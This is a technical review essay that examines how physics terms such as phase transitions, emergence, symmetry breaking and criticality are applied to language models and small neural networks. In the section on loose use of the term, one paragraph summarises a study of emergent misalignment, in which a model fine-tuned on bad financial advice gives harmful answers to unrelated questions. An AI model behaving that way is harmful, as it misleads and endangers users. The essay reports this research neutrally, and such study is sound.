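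Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still close to random. They did not think the scoring method fully explained emergence, because abrupt improvement also occurs on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

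In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object to the Brier score, a smooth metric that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps on multiple-choice tests disappear. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better. If each question has four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that spreads it evenly scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly before a model has any of the ability being tested.

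Du and colleagues plot abilities against a model's pre-training loss instead of its size. They find that abilities appear when this loss reaches a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point", according to a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the abilities disappear when the metric changes, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as counterexamples. The question remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, introduces emergent abilities as sudden, then reports that researchers dispute whether they are.

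To determine whether these are phase transitions, someone would have to vary a control parameter at several system sizes, but this debate has been about one curve at a time. If a tipping point survived every reasonable metric, that would show that ability depends steeply on loss among the models tested, which is also how a crossover looks. Finding that every curve is smooth would not rule out a transition, because the magnetisation curve of 100 spins is smooth too, and the infinite magnet still has a transition.

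Krakauer and colleagues object to the terms of the debate, arguing that in complexity science, emergence means that a system can be described in a new, simpler way that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense does not require an abrupt change. When they discuss phase transitions, they expect a control variable and an order parameter that follows a power law near the transition, which is much closer to the usage in physics.

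### Papers that borrow more of the apparatus

A few papers go further and name an order parameter. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model of 3.6 million weights on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, five times from different random starts. They had it generate text at intervals, split the text into 21-word windows, and counted the "correct" words (those that occur in the training text) and the incorrect words in each window.

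Their "primary order parameter" is the variance of this count divided by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and independent events, and they interpret a lower ratio as hidden regularity. During training, the ratio falls from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rises from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. Between epochs 230 and 250, both this ratio and another statistic have cusps and the average correct word grows from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, but the loss curve shows nothing unusual.

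The ratios for correct and incorrect words can swap values without any hidden regularity. If each word in a 21-word window is correct with probability $q$, independently of its neighbours, the number of correct words has mean $21q$ and variance $21q(1-q)$. The variance-to-mean ratio is then $1-q$ for correct words and $q$ for incorrect ones. As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The other statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution, also changes with $q$, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of a reorganisation. The cusps must have some further cause, though a brief dip in the share of correct words would push the ratio for correct words back towards 1.

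Hong and Hong take the temporary increase in errors as a sign that the model is crossing a barrier, as in a first-order transition, but they do not measure a barrier or test for hysteresis. They use training time as the control parameter, study one model size, and leave finite-size scaling to future work.

Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, do write down a scaling form, but it does not concern training. Their control parameter is depth within a finished model, $\gamma$, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. At each layer they take the vector $h$ of the model's $d$ internal activations and compute

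$$\Omega(h) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

which is 0 if all the entries are equal in size and close to 1 if a single entry dominates. They propose that the average of $\Omega$ jumps at a critical depth $\gamma_c \approx 0.42$ in sufficiently large models. For a model with $N$ weights, their scaling hypothesis is

$$m(\gamma; N) \approx N^{-\beta/\nu}\, F\big((\gamma - \gamma_c)N^{1/\nu}\big),$$

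where $m$ is the average of $\Omega$. It is the standard form for a continuous transition. They present it as a hypothesis, and they fit neither $\beta$ nor $\nu$ and do not show that curves for different models fall on top of one another.

Their published measurements give the hypothesis little support. The jump near 0.42 appears in a model with 30 billion weights, where $\Omega$ rises from 0.69 to 0.90, and in one with 11 billion, where it rises from 0.63 to 0.81. Both models have 48 layers and jump at layer 20, so the data cannot show whether the jump occurs at a fixed fraction of the depth or at a fixed layer number. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and could have distinguished the two possibilities, but its largest step is only 0.11 and occurs at layer 25, more than three-quarters of the way through. The scaling form also requires $m$ at the critical depth to shrink as models grow, but the larger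 of the two models that jump has higher values on both sides of the jump. Finally, the models come from different families and have different training data, so they are not one system at several sizes.

Alpay and Kilictas also prove that attention weights minimise a free energy. The proof is correct, but it holds for any probabilities proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, and so for the attention weights at every layer of every model. It therefore cannot show that any particular depth is critical.

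### Detecting abrupt changes in output distributions

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the broad definition of a phase transition, "a sudden shift in the qualitative behavior of a system" when a control parameter changes, but takes a more careful and exact approach to detecting one. Its method compares the whole distribution of texts that a model produces, so it does not require choosing a test score and avoids the artefacts of exact-match scoring.

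At each candidate point they pool the outputs from a few settings just below it and from equally many just above. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of a text $x$ in the two pools, one measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

If a model answers "True" 90 per cent of the time below the point and 20 per cent of the time above it, and otherwise answers "False", then $D = 0.7$. $D$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. In most experiments, Arnold and colleagues use a related distance that has the same range and is easier to estimate from samples. A local peak in the distance marks a candidate transition.

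They first varied a number in a prompt that asks whether it is larger than 42. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the distance peaks at 42, as expected for a model that can order integers. It stays flat for models without instruction tuning. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models they tried, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is tokenization, since numbers in a range below 2021 take one token and those from 2021 take two. The output does change abruptly, but the change comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary. Whole numbers also can't change by less than one, so the width of the change can't shrink towards zero.

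Next they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a trained model picks its next token. For one prompt and the smallest Pythia model, the distance peaks at temperatures near 0.02 and 0.5. The output is nearly always the same below the lower peak, varied but sensible between the peaks, and close to random above the higher peak. Arnold and colleagues consider the change near 0.5 "perhaps better described as a crossover". They found a similar one in a trivial model that draws each word according to its overall frequency, with no interaction between words.

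For training, they compared saved checkpoints of a Pythia model. With short prompts and neighbouring checkpoints, the distance has clear peaks at about 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 on the training axis. Each came from a single outlying checkpoint, after which the output returned almost to what it had been, so these peaks do not separate two phases. Pooling six checkpoints on each side averages out such outliers, but a peak near 80,000 remains, at about the time when the weights in one layer change quickly. In the summary of his thesis, *Machine Learning Phase Transitions*, Arnold (2025) uses the more cautious expression "phase-transition-like phenomena" for these results.

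A peak of this kind shows where the output changes fastest, and with enough samples it can show that the change is larger than chance would produce, but not that the change would become singular in a limit. When each pool holds a single setting and the step between settings is small, the distance that Arnold and colleagues use in most of their experiments is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to its parameter. When states follow $e^{-E/T}$, the Fisher information about temperature is the variance of the energy divided by $T^4$. For a long ring of spins with coupling 1, the Fisher information peaks near $T = 0.48$, although the ring has no transition at any temperature above zero.

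A peak that grows with the system is not enough to show a phase transition either. In the ring, the peak grows in proportion to the number of spins because a longer configuration carries more information about the temperature. When divided by the number of spins, the ring's curve settles into one smooth shape, whereas at a true transition it would develop a jump or a divergence. The same problem arises in a language model, where generating longer text could also raise the peak. Arnold and colleagues generated ten tokens at a time and leave the effects of output length and choice of model to larger studies.

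### The case for loose use, and its cost

The loose term can still be useful, because it marks an event that may be worth analysing. The probabilities language models assign to words predict how long people take to read them. This prediction improves early in training but later stops improving or gets worse, and earlier work put the turning point at about two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox compared models whose specialised heads form at very different times, and found that the turning point moves with the appearance of those heads for three of four collections of reading data. When they suppressed the heads during training, the later decline was smaller. Having an agreed name for the event helped to frame the hypothesis, and the experiment does not depend on a thermodynamic limit. Readers of this literature also know the convention, and few would expect a critical exponent after a footnote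 that treats three terms as synonyms.

The drawback is that the term suggests things that nobody has checked or that turn out to be wrong, such as unpredictability. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that can predict, before training begins, when induction heads will emerge. It uses only the number of text sequences per update and their length. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986, and model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, makes no significant difference.

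Physicists also associate transitions with universality, the finding that very different systems share the same critical exponents. Hong and Hong conclude that emergent dynamics are "scale-invariant in form", although they trained only one size of model and say they have not examined universality across sizes.

The term "phase transition" can also suggest irreversibility, because a system that has crossed a first-order transition may not return to its earlier state when the earlier conditions are restored, an effect called hysteresis. Researchers have looked for a similar effect in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work had reported that the added weights changed direction sharply at the onset of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues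 (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on bad advice, then good, then bad again, in part to test for hysteresis. They saw a sudden change of direction in the weights near step 200 of the first stage, but it did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers and did not recur in the later stages.

At first the model seemed to have a memory. About 40 examples of good advice were enough to restore its behaviour, and a second round of bad advice then had little effect. Rao and colleagues later noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again.

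## Plateaus and sudden drops from small or symmetric starting weights

Several of the language-model papers plot their results against training time, and a steep drop in such a plot need not be a transition of any kind. For some small networks, however, theorists can calculate the whole path of training and check whether the drop becomes singular in a limit.

### Two weights and their product

The simplest such network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and training should bring the product $x = ab$ to a target $s$. Take the loss to be $\frac{1}{2}(ab - s)^2$, and let the steps be so short that training becomes a continuous motion, called gradient flow. Then

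$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The speed of each weight is proportional to the size of the other, so two small weights barely move. If they start equal they stay equal, and the product obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(s - x).$$

The solution is the logistic curve $x(t) = s/\big(1 + (s/x_0 - 1)e^{-2st}\big)$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. At first $x$ grows by a constant factor per unit of time, which is invisible on a plot of the loss because $x$ is still tiny. The growth shows only when $x$ is a noticeable fraction of $s$, and it slows as the remaining gap closes. For $s = 1$ the numbers are:

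| starting product | time to reach 0.5 | time from 0.1 to 0.9 | rise divided by wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6.9 | 2.2 | 0.32 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 13.8 | 2.2 | 0.16 |

The rise always takes the same time. A smaller starting product $x_0$ only lengthens the wait beforehand, which is close to $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/x_0)$, so the curve looks more abrupt only when the plot is wide enough to show the whole wait. As $x_0$ shrinks, the rise becomes shorter relative to the wait, but very slowly. For the rise to last 1 per cent of the wait, $x_0$ would have to be about $10^{-191}$. The smallest positive number in ordinary single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, and with two starting weights of that size the rise would still last about 2 per cent of the wait.

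In this model, the point $a = b = 0$ is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The loss has no second valley in $x$ that could trap the product, and no barrier to cross. The starting point determines how long the plateau lasts, whereas a binary perceptron leaves its metastable state only after a chance fluctuation.

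### Tasks that need several parts at once

An explanation known as multi-component learning extends this arithmetic to larger networks. If a task depends on several parts of a network, and each part is useful only when the others are roughly right, each part receives a weak training signal at the start. As one part improves, the signal to the others strengthens, so learning accelerates. Induction heads, which require several weight matrices to work together, are a proposed example.

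When the starting weights are small, adding a third weight makes the plateau much longer. If three equal weights are trained toward a product of 1, each obeys $da/dt = a^2(1 - a^3)$. Starting from 0.001 each, they take about 999 units of time to bring the product to 0.5, whereas two weights starting from 0.001 each take 6.9. The product's rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 2.0 units, slightly less than with two weights. With three weights, the wait grows in proportion to one over the starting weight, rather than to the logarithm of that quantity, so the rise is a negligible part of the run even at ordinary starting values.

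Having many parts does not always produce a plateau. Suppose that a network must learn a large matrix as a sum of products of vector pairs. If the matrix has rank one, so that one pair suffices, two learned vectors must each line up with a target. In 100 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given target, so the signal is weak at first. If the matrix has full rank, the 100 pairs of learned vectors together already cover the whole space, so some signal is present from the first step, and drops that occur at different times blend together. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, ordinary gradient descent produced a clear plateau at rank 1 and rank 10 but none at rank 100. Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, did produce a plateau at rank 100. A smooth loss curve may therefore be the sum of many S-shaped ones, and whether a plateau is visible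 depends partly on the algorithm.

### Jumps between saddles

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that such a drop becomes a true discontinuity in a stated limit. A diagonal linear network predicts $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i = a_i b_i$. It is equivalent to $d$ copies of the two-weight network that share one loss, the squared error on a set of examples. Training is gradient flow from $a_i = \sqrt{2}\,\delta$ and $b_i = 0$, where $\delta$ sets the starting scale.

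In this network, every point of zero slope that is not a global minimum is a saddle. At each saddle, some coefficients are zero and the rest fit the data as well as possible without them, so the saddle is a partial solution that uses only some of the inputs.

As $\delta$ shrinks, the network takes longer to leave its starting point, and at any fixed time the weights tend to zero. To obtain a useful limit, Pesme and Flammarion measure time in units of $\ln(1/\delta)$. They prove that in this rescaled time, as $\delta \to 0$, the coefficients converge to a path that is constant except at finitely many moments, when it jumps from one saddle to the next. The path ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among those that fit the data best. The convergence is uniform on every closed, bounded time interval that contains no jump. They assume almost nothing about the data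 except that there are no exact coincidences among the inputs.

The two-weight network is the case $d = 1$. It reaches its half-way point at about $\ln(1/\delta)/s$, which is $1/s$ in time rescaled by dividing by $\ln(1/\delta)$. In rescaled time, its rise lasts $2.2/(s\ln(1/\delta))$, which tends to zero as $\delta \to 0$.

With more coefficients, the jumps are determined by a running total, kept for each coefficient, of the downhill slope of the loss in its direction. A coefficient stays at zero while its total is strictly between −1 and 1, can be positive only when the total is 1, and can be negative only when the total is −1. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance and the true coefficients are 2, 1 and 0.5, the totals grow at those rates, so the coefficients switch on at rescaled times 0.5, 1 and 2. The loss falls in steps from 2.625 to 0.625, then 0.125, then 0. Correlated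 inputs can give stranger paths. In an example from Pesme and Flammarion with the solution $(-0.2, 2)$, the coefficients go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0)$, then to $(0, 1.6)$, and only then to the solution. The first coefficient cannot change sign in one jump because its running total is continuous and takes time to move from 1 to −1.

In this limit the unit of time goes to infinity, whereas in the thermodynamic limit of a magnet the number of spins does. As the number of spins grows, the curve of magnetisation against temperature becomes steeper. In the diagonal network the number of weights stays fixed, and two are enough. The drop gets no steeper in the original time, and becomes a jump only because the unit of time grows. The network follows one deterministic path instead of having a probability distribution over states, so it has no counterpart to fluctuations, two phases with equal free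 energy, or hysteresis. The approach to the limit is also much slower than in the magnet, since making the change ten times as sharp means raising $1/\delta$ to the tenth power.

The discontinuity is still exact, so "phase transition" would be literal here if it meant only a singularity in a stated limit. But the rest of the definition fits poorly, since two weights hardly have a large-scale state. "Saddle-to-saddle" is a more informative name because it identifies the cause.

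The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Pesme and Flammarion report that in their experiments the agreement quickly gets worse after each saddle. It does suggest a test for larger networks that plays the part of finite-size scaling. Someone who suspects this mechanism can train the same network from several starting scales and check whether the plateau lengthens in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$ while the drop keeps its duration. (For tasks with three or more factors, the plateau should lengthen faster.)

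The plateau also depends on the network starting with no useful structure. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) starts the same network from coefficients learned on an earlier task. Its limit holds these starting coefficients fixed and shrinks only the imbalance between the two layers. The running total for an inherited coefficient starts at 1 if the coefficient is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the limiting path refits inherited coefficients immediately and only the missing ones are delayed.

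### The same weights with weight decay on the axis

The two-weight network does have a transition in the ordinary sense if the control parameter is a setting instead of time. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small. With decay of strength $\gamma$, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}(ab - s)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}(a^2 + b^2).$$

The loss is lowest when the product of the weights is $s - \gamma$ for $\gamma$ below $s$, and zero for any stronger decay. For $\gamma$ below $s$, each weight has size $\sqrt{s - \gamma}$, which rises from zero with infinite slope as $\gamma$ falls below $s$, as the magnetisation does at the magnet's transition. The minimum loss corresponds to the free energy, and its second derivative with respect to $\gamma$ jumps from −1 to 0 at $\gamma = s$, so the transition is second-order.

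Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the general version for networks of linear, possibly noisy units. Linear regression has no transition, a network with one hidden layer has a second-order one, and a network with two or more hidden layers has a first-order one. For example, when three weights are multiplied together and $s = 1$, the best product falls gradually as decay increases, until it reaches 0.5 at $\gamma \approx 0.40$ and jumps to zero. The point where all three weights are zero is a local minimum for every positive $\gamma$, because the gain from a better fit is only cubic in the weights while the penalty is quadratic.

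A system of two weights can have a singularity because the rule that finite systems are smooth applies only at a positive temperature, where every configuration has some probability. Taking the exact minimum of the loss amounts to setting the temperature to zero, a limit Ziyin and Ueda state explicitly. With any noise in the weights, a two-weight network would show a rounded curve. For one hidden layer, the transition point does not depend on the number of weights, which Ziyin and Ueda count as an advantage over theories that hold only for infinitely large networks.

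They also trained such networks from the origin with added noise. With one hidden layer, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell without ever rising. With more hidden layers, it climbed slowly before dropping, as it would if the weights had to cross a barrier. Both runs have a plateau and a sudden drop, but the weights drift away from a saddle in the first and escape from a local minimum in the second. The two runs would look alike on a plot of the loss that is too coarse to show the small climb.

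### Hidden units that start out alike

Small weights are one reason for a plateau, and symmetry is another. If two hidden units in a two-layer network swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same for every input, so $K$ hidden units can be arranged in $K!$ ways without changing the output. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla calculated how this symmetry slows training.

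The student is a "soft committee machine", which adds up the outputs of $K$ hidden units. Each unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the $N$ inputs. A teacher of the same design, with $M$ hidden units, supplies the answers, and the student sees each random example once. If $J_i$ is the weight vector of student unit $i$ and $B_n$ that of teacher unit $n$, the order parameters are the overlaps

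$$R_{in} = J_i \cdot B_n, \qquad Q_{ik} = J_i \cdot J_k.$$

$R_{in}$ measures how closely student unit $i$ matches teacher unit $n$, and $Q_{ik}$ measures how similar student units $i$ and $k$ are. For large $N$, the error on new examples depends on the weights only through these overlaps and the teacher's own, which are fixed. In the limit $N \to \infty$, the overlaps follow deterministic ordinary differential equations, where time is the number of examples divided by $N$. If the student and teacher have three units each, there are 15 equations.

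In the solution, the error falls briefly and then follows an S-shaped curve. The overlaps first move to a symmetric state in which every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. For $K = M = 3$, this state has $R_{in} \approx 0.26$ for every student-teacher pair and an error of 0.0203, against 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero. The overlaps stay there for a long time because, as Kinzel explains, the state attracts in almost every direction and repels only weakly in one or a few. Eventually the student units specialise, as each one's overlap with one teacher unit grows at the expense of its overlaps with the others, and the error falls to zero.

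Saad and Solla calculate that near the symmetric state, at a learning rate of 0.1, a small difference among the overlaps grows by a factor of $e$ roughly every 217 examples per input. Random starting weights give differences of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the plateau's length, measured in these periods, grows as $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$. They started their runs with overlaps no larger than $10^{-12}$, which corresponds to $N$ of about $10^{24}$.

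Taking the system size to infinity therefore does not by itself make this drop discontinuous. For a fixed initial difference, the limit $N \to \infty$ removes the randomness and leaves a smooth curve. For a random start, the plateau grows without bound, and the drop would become a jump only if time were divided by $\ln N$, the same kind of rescaling as in the saddle-to-saddle theorem.

Plateaus depend on the training rule as well as the symmetry. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (Inoue, Park and Okada) compares ordinary and natural gradient descent on the same loss surface, with the same symmetry. Natural gradient descent corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units are similar. In the limit of a low learning rate, natural gradient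 descent has no plateau, however similar the units are.

### Specialisation as an equilibrium transition

The same networks have phase transitions in the strict sense when the amount of data is varied. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, calculate these transitions for students and teachers with equal numbers of hidden units. They use the same high-noise simplification used for the binary perceptron, and their control parameter, here $\lambda$, is again the number of examples per weight divided by the noise strength. The weights are continuous, the weight vectors have fixed lengths, and $N$ goes to infinity.

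They describe the student by three numbers: the overlap $R$ of each unit with its own teacher unit, the overlap $S$ with each of the other teacher units, and the overlap $C$ between student units. The order parameter is $R - S$, which is zero for an unspecialised student. They find its value at each $\lambda$ by minimising a free energy that depends on $R$, $S$ and $C$.

The result depends on the activation function, which is the nonlinearity each hidden unit applies. For S-shaped (sigmoidal) units and $K = 2$, the transition is continuous, and $|R - S|$ grows from zero at $\lambda \approx 23.7$ in proportion to the square root of the distance from that point. For three or more sigmoidal units, the transition is first-order. With $K = 5$, a specialised state appears as a local minimum at $\lambda \approx 44.3$ and becomes the favoured state at 46.6, where the error jumps. The unspecialised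 minimum lasts until 62.8, after which it is replaced by a poorly performing state with $R < S$ that persists however much data is added. In very large hidden layers, the jump is at 69.1, and the unspecialised state stays metastable for any amount of data proportional to the number of weights.

Rectified linear units (ReLU), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have a continuous transition for every $K$. It lies at $\lambda \approx 6.1$ for two units, 6.2 for ten, and exactly $2\pi$ in the limit of many. In that last limit the formulas of Oostwal and colleagues reduce to a free energy per hidden unit of

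$$g(R) = \lambda\left[\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{1-R^2} + R\arcsin R}{2\pi}\right] - \frac{1}{2}\ln(1-R^2),$$

where the bracket is the error. Near $R = 0$ the quadratic part of $g$ is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \lambda/2\pi)R^2$. Its sign changes at $\lambda = 2\pi$, exactly as the magnet's changes at $T = 1$, and two valleys move away from zero on either side. Up to that point the error is flat at about 0.091. At twice the critical value, $R$ is about 0.75 in size and the error has fallen to 0.044.

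The valley at negative $R$ is specific to ReLU. A unit that points the wrong way computes $\max(0, -x)$, and adding $x$ gives the correct output, $\max(0, x)$. The other units can together supply this linear term, so in large networks the anti-aligned student performs as well as the aligned one. Sigmoidal units have no such identity, which helps to explain why their competing state performs so much worse.

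Oostwal and colleagues checked the theory by simulating networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units, at a lower noise level than the calculation assumes. They found one good and one clearly worse state with sigmoidal units, and two states of similar quality with ReLU. These results support the theory qualitatively, but they don't test how the behavior changes with network size because all the simulations used the same size.

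Other calculations, which don't assume high noise, also find that the kind of transition depends on the activation function. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines* found a first-order transition for large sigmoidal networks at any noise level, while Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, found a continuous one for ReLU. Both use the replica method under a standard simplifying assumption about its solution. The activation function also matters when the hidden layer grows along with the input. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) shows one activation function that gives no transition, one that gives a continuous transition and one that gives a discontinuous transition.

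Oostwal and colleagues call the training plateaus counterparts of these equilibrium transitions. Both arise from the interchangeability of hidden units, but one does not imply the other, since natural gradient descent removes the plateau without changing the free energy.

### Sharp moments in very large networks

A transition can also occur at a definite training time in the limit of infinite network size, without rescaling time by the length of the plateau. The clearest example is a large symmetric matrix of random noise, scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2, plus a signal of strength $\theta$ along one direction. In the limit of infinite size, when $\theta$ is below 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2 and its eigenvector has no overlap with the signal. Above 1, an isolated eigenvalue appears at $\theta + 1/\theta$, and the squared overlap becomes $1 - 1/\theta^2$.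 This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. If training strengthens the signal smoothly, the squared overlap stays at zero until $\theta$ passes 1, then starts to grow, with a kink at that point.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proves a theorem about a spectral transition at a finite training time, involving isolated eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) maps when an informative eigenvalue separates from the rest. Depending on the starting variance and learning rate, it can separate after a single update or at a later time $t_c$, and in some regimes the separation is only temporary. These are the strongest candidates for a strict transition along training steps, because the limit is one of infinite size and the order parameter is explicit.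 The loss need not drop at the same moment.

Specialisation in wide networks is less settled. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) let the width $k$ and the input dimension grow in proportion, so the number of overlaps also becomes infinite. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, which requires the teacher's weights only up to a rotation that mixes the hidden units. At this stage, no student unit resembles any particular teacher unit. Later, a positive fraction of the student units align with individual teacher units, and the loss falls again.

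Zhou and colleagues estimate when this happens. The largest overlap $\omega$ grows at a rate proportional to $\omega^{r-1}$, where $r$ is the degree of the activation function's first term above the quadratic. For $r = 3$, the overlap follows the same growth law as the product of three weights, staying small for a long time and then rising quickly. In this case, at a fixed learning rate, the waiting time grows roughly as $k^{2.5}$, where $k$ is the width, so doubling the width multiplies the wait by more than five. Simulations at widths up to 560 agree with the predicted times for $r$ from 3 to 6.

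This is scaling evidence about when the units specialise, not how sharply they do so. The starting value of $\omega$ shrinks only as $\sqrt{\log k / k}$ and is still roughly 0.2 at the largest width, so even there the wait is not very long compared with the rise. Zhou and colleagues have no closed set of equations for the period after specialisation begins, so they have no limiting curve for comparison.

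### Literal and loose symmetry breaking

In all these two-layer networks, "symmetry breaking" has a literal meaning, because exchanging hidden units leaves the loss unchanged but turns one trained network into a different one. Kinzel gives a simpler case, where the task is to find the direction that separates two overlapping clouds of data points. The energy is the same for a direction $W$ and its opposite, $-W$. Below a critical number of points per dimension, the solution has no overlap with the true direction, and above it the size of the overlap grows like the magnetisation of a magnet. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions, the onset is rounded, as expected for a finite system.

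Even the literal use needs some care. Gradient descent can only amplify differences between units that are already present at the random start, because two units with exactly equal weights receive exactly equal updates and never separate. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* points out that specialisation leaves the exact interchangeability of the units intact, and that the probability distribution over trained networks may also remain symmetric. Over many random starts, unit 1 is as likely as unit 2 to imitate a given teacher unit, so a plain average of the overlaps would show no specialisation, just as a plain average of $m$ hides the order in a magnet. Before averaging, Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by matching student units to teacher units in the way that maximises the total overlap.

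Physicists also distinguish spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which symmetric rules lead to an asymmetric outcome, from explicit breaking, in which the rules themselves favour one outcome, as an external field does in a magnet. Specialisation is spontaneous, since the units could swap jobs and the network would fit the data equally well. Ersoy and colleagues (2026) study explicit breaking in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*. They isolate the symmetry in a solvable model and show that breaking it explicitly produces the directions in weight space that carry information about the task. Adding noise to the data restores the broken symmetries through a sequence of BBP transitions.

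The loose use of "symmetry breaking" for any new internal structure can mislead. In a diagonal linear network, the coefficients switch on one after another. Unless the inputs are interchangeable in the data, there is no symmetry between them to break, and the data alone determine which coefficient comes first. The only symmetry that breaks is the one that reverses the signs of both weights in a pair, and it has no effect on any prediction. Under the loose use, each step would still count as symmetry breaking because it singles out one input from many. In the binary perceptron, the overlap with the teacher jumps to 1 without any symmetry breaking.

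The same question arises when a new structure appears in a language model. The attention heads within a layer are interchangeable, like hidden units, so a claim that they break this symmetry can be tested. If the claim is true, the heads should be statistically alike before the event and play distinct roles after it, and which head takes which role should vary between random starts. If all the heads change in the same way, the exchange symmetry is intact, even if the change is abrupt.

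## Criticality: signals in untrained networks and critical settings in training

Like "symmetry breaking", "criticality" is used both literally and loosely in work on neural networks. The clearest literal use concerns untrained deep networks with random weights, because theorists can calculate how a signal changes from layer to layer in them.

### Two inputs in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found a transition between order and chaos in deep networks with random weights. Each layer has $N$ units with an activation function $\phi$ such as tanh. The weights are independent, with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases (the constants added to the weighted sums) have variance $\sigma_b^2$. The control parameter is $\sigma_w^2$, with $\sigma_b^2$ held fixed. As $N$ goes to infinity, the sums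 in each layer follow a bell curve, whose variance $q$ soon settles at a fixed value $q^*$ as depth increases.

Suppose that two different inputs pass through the same network, and let $c$ be the correlation between their sums in a given layer. The order parameter is $\rho = 1 - c$, which is zero if the two signals have become identical. Each layer multiplies a small $\rho$ by the susceptibility

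$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $z$ is a standard normal random number. Large weights amplify the difference between the signals, while the flat ends of tanh reduce it. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the signals converge, and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs move apart until $\rho$ settles at a positive value, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, is the edge of chaos.

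Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how many layers this takes. In the ordered phase $\rho$ decays as $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $l$ is the layer number and $\xi = -1/\ln\chi_1$ is the depth scale. In the chaotic phase $\rho$ also approaches its final value exponentially. The depth scale $\xi$ diverges as the boundary is approached from either side. For tanh units with a bias variance of 0.05, figures in Caesar's *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) imply that $\xi$ is about 47 layers when $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.1 below the boundary, and about 470 when it is 0.01 below.

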